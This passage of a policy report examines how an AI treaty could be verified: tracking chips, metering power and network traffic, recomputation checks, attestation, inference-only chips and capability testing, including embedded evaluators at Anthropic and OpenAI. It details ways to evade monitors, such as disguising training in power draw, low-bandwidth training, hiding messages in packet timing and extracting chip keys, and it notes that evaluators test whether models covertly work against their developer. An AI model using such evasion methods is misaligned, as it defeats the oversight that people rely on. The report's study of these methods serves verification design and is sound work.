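The last four rows agree fairly well, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and described its figure as a range of possible outcomes. ChinaTalk's analyst projected that figure forward, and Epoch AI's resale model draws on it. The diversion estimate rests on firmer evidence, although two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total and courts have yet to test most of the allegations. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5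 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly claims that only $510 million worth reached China.

The other large case resembles the accounting sum at the start of this section. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A treaty inspector would demand an explanation for the difference of 50,000, although it does not prove that the chips went to China. ChinaTalk reports that American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, found that the company's ownership is opaque and may lead back to China. C4ADS examined only six months of government records, and considers its count of diverted chips almost certainly too low.

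Visits by the supplier do not rule out smuggling either. A broker ordered 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company, and the order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Epoch AI still counts these chips as smuggled.

Trade statistics offer another check, because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two sides' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, for example when one country records where goods were made and the other where they were going. If both countries had recorded serial numbers, investigators could have matched the shipments one by one. In March 2025, the United States asked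 Malaysia to monitor every Nvidia chip that entered the country, and Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules (Fortune, 2025). That request is probably the nearest precedent for a state's duty to track chips.

Smuggled chips would be a problem for the first register even if China intended to comply. Selling them is legal in China, but owners may fear that declaring them would expose their suppliers to American prosecutors. Drafters could include an amnesty covering how declared chips reached their owners. This would probably bring many chips into the register, though the US Congress might not accept it.

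### Existing chips or only new ones

Scher and colleagues argue that parties must locate existing chips as well as track new ones. They acknowledge that some other plans leave out existing chips, and the case for doing so is that rapid growth would soon make those chips a small share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. If the total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach about 52 million by the end of the year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds similar growth in sales, with the computing power sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year. After three more years of 2.6-fold annual growth, the chips existing at the end of 2026 would make up only 6% of the total, and many would no longer work.

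Scher and colleagues reply that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Even 0.5% of 52 million chips is 260,000, which together could reach the ban threshold in little more than an hour. The growth argument also depends on companies continuing to buy chips at the present rate under a treaty that forbade most of the training they buy them for. If purchases slowed, the old chips would remain a large share of the stock for longer.

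They add that voluntary registration would not be enough, because each of the two main powers would suspect the other of hiding chips. Updating old chips with monitoring software would not solve this, since owners in unknown locations can decline the update.

Their claim seems right for a ban as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, but it is weaker for a treaty that allows large training runs and only slows the most advanced developers. Under such a treaty, an untracked 6% of the world's chips would probably not be enough to overtake the frontier, and tracking new chips might be adequate after a few years. The parties would be more exposed at first, since untracked chips would still make up about 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two.

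Most existing chips should not be hard to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and their inventories could supply most of the entries in the first register. The other 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, was spread among far more owners.

Chips scrapped before the treaty would complicate the count even if every owner were honest. Epoch AI's sales figures do not subtract retired chips, and the upper end of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the lower end. A treaty body could replace these estimates with manufacturers' sales lists, but a chip scrapped in 2024 without paperwork would still appear to be missing. The IAEA had a similar task in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after secretly building and dismantling nuclear weapons. Inspectors went through years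 of operating records to judge whether the country's first inventory was complete. Those records came from a few state facilities, whereas AI chips have passed through thousands of private companies.

The companion treaty's notes suggest banning all production of new AI chips if the parties cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling. Inspectors would then have to confirm that factories had closed or were making only other kinds of chip. The world would lose the benefits of new hardware, and the parties would still have to find existing chips.

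## Checking what declared data centres compute

While 512 of Harrow Point's 2,048 chips trained the declared translation model, the other 1,536 could be serving business customers or secretly training another model. A full chip count would not show which, and an inspector in the server room would see and hear the same thing in either case. If those 1,536 chips were secretly training a model, they could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold in about a week.

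The operator has to prove that its data centre does only permitted work without handing over its model or its customers' conversations. Copying everything in the servers' memory would show what they are computing, but the copy would contain both, and a rival government could start running the model the same day.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Mauricio Baker and four colleagues published in July 2025, sorts the available verification methods into six layers. Each layer would provide largely independent evidence, so a state would have to defeat several at once to cheat undetected.

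| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its activity | Governments may distrust the supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments indicate the total amount of computing, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Inspectors need separate secure computers, and some technical problems remain unsolved |
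| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Results depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and matter most in the search for hidden sites.

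The framework covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 2,000 chips running for 60 days perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI draft's ban threshold. A treaty with a threshold that low would need more sensitive monitoring than the framework was designed to provide.

### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors can count chips, trace cables and look for unrecorded connections to the outside, but they can't watch all the time. In nuclear plants, the IAEA deals with this problem by leaving cameras and seals in place between visits. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes something similar for data centres. Cameras, sensors or guards would record who enters the building and which devices they touch. Other sensors would detect suspicious radio signals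 and sounds from the servers, and would send the other party only an alarm. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the monitoring equipment.

Physical security does not reveal what the chips are computing, but the instruments that provide such evidence are unreliable without it. A power meter, for example, does not measure electricity supplied through a cable that bypasses it.

### Power and heat

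Electricity use shows clearly whether a data centre is switched off. *notes on software based compute usage verification* points out that inspectors could visit a large site and see whether it is using huge amounts of power and cooling. Harrow Point draws up to 3.1 megawatts for 2,048 chips, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including other equipment. The 32 chips that could reach the ban threshold in a year would draw nearly 50 kilowatts, which should stand out in a building that is supposed to be idle.

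Almost all this electricity turns into heat, so the cooling system provides a second measure of power use. Water that carries away 3.1 megawatts and warms by 10°C has to flow at about 74 litres per second. If the water removes much more heat than the metered electricity would produce, the building probably has another power supply.

Inspectors need to estimate from a running data centre's power use how much computing it is doing. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a plan by Lucid Computing, which makes verification tools, sets a target of at most 10% error for this estimate. At Harrow Point, a 10% error could conceal the work of about 205 chips, which would reach the ban threshold in 56 days.

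Changes in a data centre's power draw over time can reveal more than the total it uses. In a large training run, the chips all calculate at once and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results. Inference has no such regular cycle because customers' requests arrive at irregular times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this beat in power use even when it speeds up or slows down. It needs only a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

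They also tested eight strategies for disguising a run, and only one defeated the detector. The strongest form of that strategy hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by between 93% and 267%.

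These are good results for a cheap instrument, but they come entirely from simulated data. The detector responds to a regular cycle, so other programs with a similar cycle can trigger it. If a treaty body tested 500 data centres once a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 180 false alarms a year, and the body would need some other way to investigate each one.

The simulations also test the detector on a very large run, which replaces the inference that uses nine tenths of the data centre's peak power. Even the compliant data centre uses the other tenth for small training and fine-tuning jobs. In a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth is 10,000 chips, which could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold in 28 hours.

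Measurements closer to the chips give more detail. In a 2026 experiment cited by Kimpson and colleagues, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a fast probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2% using the chips' own readings of power, memory use and other activity, but their accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when these were deliberately disguised. Inspectors who use these readings must also trust hardware that the operator controls.

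### Network traffic

Training a large model on many chips involves far more communication than running it. After each training step, the chips exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter should change. A model with 10¹² parameters has the same number of gradients, and each takes up 2 bytes in a common format. Suppose the chips have to exchange them over a link of 25 gigabits per second, the MIRI draft's limit for separate clusters. A single transfer takes:

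10¹² gradients × 2 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ (25 × 10⁹ bits per second) = 640 seconds

If the calculation for each step takes a second, the chips will spend more than 99% of their time waiting.

Text needs little bandwidth by comparison. Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), the usual format for sending tokens to customers adds about 200 bytes to each one. Servers that produce 100,000 tokens a second would therefore send about 20 megabytes a second, less than 1% of what the link can carry.

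Inspectors could monitor this traffic, or the treaty could limit it physically. AI Futures Project's Plan A would remove the fast network between racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) and keep only the network that carries customers' prompts and the answers. A limit of about 10 megabytes per second for each rack might leave enough capacity for compressed text, but it would be a problem for services that generate video.

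Reinforcement learning makes traffic a less reliable sign of training. The model's attempts at tasks travel as text, so the traffic of the chips that produce them looks much like that of chips serving customers. A smaller group of chips can calculate the changes to the model and send out a new version from time to time.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests requiring operators to account for more than 95% of their computation, leaving less than 5% for secret training. But *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a chip's arithmetic units typically run at less than 10% of capacity while the chip generates text. The operator might have to fill the unused capacity with otherwise useless calculations that inspectors can check, which would waste electricity.

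Developers can also train with much less communication by having several groups of chips each train their own copy of a model and only occasionally exchange compressed updates. The developers of Covenant-72B, a medium-sized open model, compressed the updates 146-fold and exchanged them once every 30 steps. With the same compression, a model with 10¹² parameters would need the 25-gigabit link for about 9 seconds every 30 steps, instead of 640 seconds every step. There is little evidence on whether this would work for a frontier model. Covenant-72B used about 20 groups of chips, and a frontier data centre might need thousands.

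A strict limit would still help. At 10 megabytes per second, the same compressed exchange would take about 46 minutes. If each step took 10 seconds, training would be roughly ten times slower than with no limit.

Regularly erasing the servers' memory would make secret training harder still, because the operator would lose any progress it had not yet sent elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes doing this every few minutes. But in a first test by Amodo Design, a British engineering company, erasing one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might reduce the time to about 43 minutes.

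### Repeating samples of declared work

Power use and network traffic provide indirect evidence. Recomputation is a more direct check. The operator declares what each chip did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work to see whether they get the same result. Cankaya describes this procedure for inference.

1. A tap on each link out of the servers calculates hashes of the data that pass through. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, but the hash does not reveal the data.
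2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspecting party. The operator keeps the data, along with a list of the tasks they belong to.
3. Inspectors later choose hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed-off set of computers inside the data centre.
4. Each side has its own computers there. Both sets run the declared task again, compare the result with the recorded output, and check that the treaty allows the task.
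5. If the two sides' computers agree, they release a short verdict. The data stay in the building.

The operator commits itself to a record before it knows which parts inspectors will check, so it can't prepare honest answers only for those parts. If it doesn't produce data that matches the record, it fails the check. If repeating a calculation gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

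The odds are the same as in a search for missing chips. If 1% of the recorded segments are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that inspectors need 3,200 checks to have a 96% probability of finding a false rate of 0.1%. This number is the same however much work the data centre does, so a larger data centre can hide more work within the same percentage. In one with 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the work equals the output of 100 chips, which could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold in 116 days.

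Inspectors could check a training run in the same way, by starting from a saved copy of the model and repeating the next stretch of training. Harrow Point's planned run lasts 14 days (336 hours). If the operator saved a copy every hour, 300 checks would repeat almost the entire run. If it saved a copy about every 12 seconds, dividing the run into 100,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat only 0.3% of the run, but the operator would have to store far more copies. Each copy of a large model takes up terabytes, so drafters would have to weigh the extra storage against the repeated computation.

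Repeating a computation honestly may not give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the type of chip or on which customers' requests the chip handles together. When a model generates text, a tiny difference may change which of two almost equally likely words it picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. If so, the hash of the repeated answer would not match the hash of the original.

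*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes only to show that nobody has altered the records. The repeated calculation has to match the original within a tolerance that depends on the number format. A wide tolerance gives a cheater room to alter results, while a narrow one causes false alarms.

If honest work failed to match in 0.5% of cases, 300 checks of an honest data centre would produce at least one mismatch 78% of the time, so inspectors could not treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating. They would need ten times as many checks to tell an honest operator from one that falsified 1% of its segments. With 3,000 checks, they would expect about 15 mismatches from the honest operator and 45 from the other.

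Operators can avoid most of this by fixing the order of calculations. Cankaya mentions Verde, a system that gets results identical to the last bit on several Nvidia chips. It does this partly by using 32-bit numbers, which are slower than the formats developers normally choose. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports that making results repeatable slows computation by about 5%, which seems modest given how much clearer it makes the test.

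Recomputation checks only what the operator has recorded. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore put their taps on every line between the data centre and the outside world. An operator might still train a secret model inside, but sending it out would leave a record that the operator would later have to explain. Their gateway device would also remove ways to hide messages in ordinary traffic, such as in the timing of data packets. This protection depends on guards and inspectors stopping anyone from carrying a storage drive out of the building.

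### Attestation and location checks

A chip can also provide evidence of which software it is running. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains how this works in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When a program starts, the chip records which software it is running. An inspector sends a fresh random number, and the chip uses its key to sign both the number and the record. The signature shows that the response is new and comes from that chip, and the inspector can compare the recorded software with an approved list.

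Lucid Computing is building software of this kind, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*. The software would give outsiders a yes or no answer on whether a chip was running a particular model or training a new one. This protects privacy well, but the answer is only as reliable as the chip's security. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from protected systems made by Intel and AMD, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An operator always has physical access to its own servers, and a government could spend far more on an attack.

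A signing key can also help locate a chip. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Repeating the test from servers in different places narrows down the chip's location.

Delays along the route make the result less precise, but they can't make a distant chip appear close. The method could show that a chip registered in Johor had left the region, but it could hardly detect a move across the strait to Singapore. It also fails if somebody extracts the chip's key and answers in its place. Inspectors would still have to visit to confirm which building a chip is in.

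### Who builds the monitoring devices

A device that one government trusts may be unacceptable to another. The United States would suspect a Chinese-built network tap in a Chinese data centre of leaving out traffic that China wanted to hide, and China would suspect an American-built tap of stealing data.

Inspecting the device more closely might not help. Cankaya describes how researchers created a hidden weakness in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. Such a change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya suggests giving up on building complex shared processors and assuming that each government trusts only chips made in its own country.

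His alternative relies on parts without electronics. An optical splitter consists of fused glass fibres that send the same light to two places, and both governments can inspect it under a microscope. The inspecting party's tap calculates the hashes, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own data to check that the tap has sent nothing else. Each side can then check the result without trusting the other's processor.

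Governments will also worry that monitoring devices could disrupt the data centre. A power meter clamped around a cable can't switch anything off, but equipment that data must pass through can interrupt a service, by accident or on purpose, and software inside a chip might be able to disable the chip. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that can enforce rules as well as monitor compliance, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

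China has already objected to tracking and shutdown functions in chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any kill switch or backdoor. Free Times reports that China still cites this dispute as a reason to distrust Western verification technology.

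These objections apply more strongly to chip attestation than to meters and splitters. An American company that controlled a location check would learn where China's chips are. A treaty could let each government run the checks on its own territory while the other side observed, and could ban remote shutdown functions from monitoring equipment. The parties would lose a quick way to enforce the treaty, but China would be more likely to accept the equipment.

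### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed avoiding much of this monitoring by changing the chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips suitable for training frontier models and instead make chips that could run existing models but would be too inefficient to train new ones. The pause on training would last about ten years. The United States and China would both have to agree, and each would need a way to verify the other's compliance.

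Yuan and Long explain that generating text requires a lot of memory but little arithmetic, while most current chips have the opposite balance. A chip with plenty of memory and less arithmetic capacity could serve customers well but train models slowly. However, a model also has to read each customer's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, so designers would have to provide enough capacity for prompts but too little for useful training. Training and inference also consist largely of the same kinds of multiplication, so governments would want independent testers to try to get around a finished chip's limits on training before relying on them.

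Reinforcement learning is another difficulty, because inference-only chips could produce a model's attempts at tasks while a smaller number of old training chips did the rest of the training. Holliday suggests that the inference-only chips could run only approved models, which would exclude models still in training. But each chip would then have to check reliably that its model was approved, and governments would again have to trust complex hardware.

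The new chips would not prevent people from using approved models for forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors would have to examine how people use any model capable of such research. Because inference requires relatively few chips, inspectors would need to monitor nearly all the relevant clusters to be confident.

Existing chips remain the largest gap. Tens of millions of H100-equivalents can already train models, and the proposal needs inspectors to find and monitor most of them until they wear out. Fithian thinks this is manageable because cheating on a useful scale would be conspicuous. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. This supports his view if the treaty only has to prevent a larger model than Astra, but cheating would be less conspicuous if better training methods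 reduced the number of chips required, or if the cap were as low as the MIRI draft's. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political willingness, which he says could change quickly if AI causes serious disruption.

### How ready the tools are

No government could buy a complete monitoring system today. The field is small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a meeting in May on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew just over 100 researchers and engineers. According to Free Times, the US government holds that the tools are not mature enough to support a treaty.

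Amodo Design publishes grades for each part of a recomputation-based system. According to Lucid Computing's summary of the grades, there has been significant progress on the algorithms, but not on most of what is needed to turn them into a working system. Amodo gives a grade of "not on track" to the security of the recomputation servers, the reporting of results, the checks on how taps are installed, and physical security. Nobody has started testing recomputation against determined attackers.

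Lucid plans to start filling this gap with a testbed in a government-funded European research institute. It will add monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, while the institute continues to use them for real work. Lucid wants to test claims about where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they are running. One device will start before the rest of the server, check its basic software and sign the power readings. A special network card will measure and limit traffic. Another computer will compare these signals with a signed list of jobs and issue a receipt.

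The institute also chooses and runs the attacks, without showing Lucid the plan. They include false attestations, fraudulent power readings and physical tampering. The institute and Lucid will publish the results even if the equipment fails. The institute's independence is probably the most valuable part of the project, because a company that tests its own security has little reason to look for embarrassing weaknesses. Lucid has so far published targets but no results. The targets include detecting unauthorised movement of the chips and network traffic above an agreed limit.

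Sixteen chips are also very few. Lucid describes scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips as an unsolved problem and says its own design "is not a treaty-grade verification stack".

The available time estimates cover different stages of the work, so they are not alternatives to each other.

| Stage | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of a gateway that hashes all traffic | A small team's work for a few months | Cost estimate by Cankaya and colleagues |
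| Attacked prototype on 16 chips | 18 months | Project plan by Lucid Computing |
| Installing equipment in existing data centres | Weeks or months | Design requirement set by Cankaya, assuming that suppliers already exist |
| New AI chips with trustworthy monitoring built in | Years | Hardware lead times, according to Cankaya |

An 18-month project that began at the end of 2026 would finish in mid-2028. Manufacturers would then need time to produce the equipment, and governments would need time to inspect it. A treaty that depended on these tools might therefore have to operate without them for two years or more, unless governments spent much more on development.

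Checks on inference may be ready before checks on training. In the discussion under *a system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and auditing finished models until inspectors can verify training directly.

### If states sign before the tools are ready

States that wanted to act sooner could agree to keep chips switched off until inspectors can check how they are used. Inspectors could confirm that the chips are off with existing power meters, cameras and seals. The rule would also give operators a strong reason to install better monitoring equipment as soon as it became available.

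At 2025 rental prices of $2 to $3 an hour per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would lose about $5 million to $7 million for each day it stood idle. The chips cost roughly $3 billion. Cankaya wants monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At 1%, about a week of rental income would cover the equipment, and even at 10%, about two months would.

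A complete shutdown would deprive hospitals, companies and users of services they depend on. *notes on software based compute usage verification* considers letting owners run inference on a list of approved models instead. Until recomputation was ready, inspectors would have to use cruder measures, such as removing the fast networks between racks, limiting the remaining traffic and metering power. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that its more aggressive measures, such as frequent memory wipes, could probably delay training by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough.

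The two approaches could work together. Every covered cluster would start switched off, except those running approved models for essential services under these limits. Other data centres could reopen as inspectors approved their equipment. The United States and China could restart similar amounts of capacity at each stage, so that neither gained an advantage from faster installation. Permitted training would come last, under inspectors' direct supervision. Some older chips might never be worth fitting with monitoring equipment, and their owners would probably ask for compensation.

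## Testing models against agreed capability limits

Inspectors could check every calculation at Harrow Point and still not know what the finished translation model can do. If a treaty limits capability, such as the ability to help with biological weapons, somebody has to test the models themselves. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, such tests determine which projects may continue. The MIRI draft also depends on them, to show whether its computation thresholds have become too loose.

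### From a limit to a test

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified thing. Many older evaluations treated the model as a chatbot and asked it questions, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Evaluators now also give models a computer, some tools and a task with many steps. Elicitation is the attempt to find out the most a model can do. Evaluators switch off its safety filters, try different instructions and sometimes train it further. They can easily stop too early, because rewording a prompt can change the results significantly, as Scholefield and colleagues point out.

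The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of biology knowledge probably can't help anyone build a weapon, but a model that passes may not be able to either. He recommends tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. For example, volunteers could attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that needs skills similar to those for building a weapon, half of them with the model and half with only the internet. Such a trial could take months, far too long to repeat at every stage of a training run.

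Developers can use evaluations as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write safety cases. For the translation model, the main claim might be that it can't give useful help with weapons. The developer would support this with test scores, evidence that the testers had brought out the model's full ability, and reasons to think that nobody could cheaply add the missing skills later. Reviewers could then challenge each step of the argument.

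When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stated in 2024 that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, so a strict version of Miotti and Wasil's rule would stop many harmless projects. Under Righetti's assumption, a dangerous project could continue until somebody found a test that revealed the danger.

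### One model from plan to release

Before the translation model's 14-day run starts, the developer would file a forecast of the model's abilities, based on smaller models trained in the same way. The parties would also agree in advance on the tests and on the scores that would stop the run, because later each side would already know which scores suited it.

During training, evaluators would examine checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. Suppose they take one every two days and need three days to test it. If training continues during the test, it will use another 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a fifth of the whole run, before the results arrive. The developer would therefore have to pause during tests, or the parties would have to set the stopping score well below the real limit. A checkpoint can also look weaker than it is, because the developer has not yet trained it to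 follow instructions or use tools. Evaluators would have to do some of that training on a copy.

The next tests should come before the developer's own staff use the model. In January 2025 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, argued that testing before release is not enough because models can be dangerous earlier. The Hugging Face break-in later happened during an internal exercise. At this stage evaluators would also test the software meant to catch a misbehaving model. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system, and in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

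Before release, evaluators would test the final version with its safeguards on, to see whether users can get around them, and with its safeguards off, because someone who stole the model could remove them. Outside testers have had little time for this. Their longest continuous access for pre-release tests at OpenAI was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The evaluators would also record a hash of the tested model's parameters, so that anyone could later confirm that the released model was the same one. They would need to test the model again if it was later fine-tuned or given powerful new tools.

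### Who could stop the run

Besides testing the model, auditors under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would examine the developer's information security and governance. These matter because a thief could copy and retrain a model that passed its tests, and managers could ignore a bad result. The institutes overseeing the audits could order a pause if they judged the risks unacceptable.

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could request checkpoints from any run that requires approval, including the finished model. If tests on these pointed to worrying capabilities or behaviour, the body could pause that run or a whole class of similar runs. Pausing the whole class would be useful if a new training method produced an unexpected ability, because other developers might be using the same method.

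A mistaken test result would do more damage under the Conditional treaty than under Scher and colleagues' proposal, which bans large training runs whatever the tests show. A dangerous ability that evaluators missed would be in a model trained with at most 10²⁴ FLOP under that ban, but could be in the most capable model in the world under the Conditional treaty. Both texts also give officials a lot of discretion through words such as "unacceptable" and "worrying". A government whose project was paused would suspect its rivals of wanting to slow it down, which is another reason to agree on the stopping scores in advance.

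### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Treaty inspectors would need similar access, so what happened after these promises gives some idea of what developers will concede.

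Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

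Anthropic compares its use of embedded evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), it holds that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, does poorly on independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

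OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the terms. It draws on the evaluators' announcements, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and the passages of OpenAI's post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Subject | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
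|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Redactions; staff statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
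| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, on agreed terms | Redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models for six weeks | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which nobody has defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

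Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

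Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the assessment's scope. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", and OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers fear Apollo may be unable to reach a definite finding.

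A treaty could tolerate some of these terms. Redactions in a public report matter less if other governments receive the full text. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a treaty could give an international body the same access. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible as long as the international body hears of the problems at once. But a developer under inspection should not choose which of its employees the inspectors may interview.

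Even generous access is of limited use without enough people and time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

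### What a test result can prove

Evaluators can sometimes prove that a model has an ability. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. One range represents a company's network, and taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10.

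One complete attack shows that the model can carry one out, at least on a network that, like this range, has no active defenders. The success rate is much less certain. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%, so some of the apparent improvement could be luck. Failures are even weaker evidence, because a model that failed all ten attempts might still have a true success rate of about one in four. AISI has also found that models get further when they can use more computation during the attack, so a failure is evidence only about the amount of computation the model was given.

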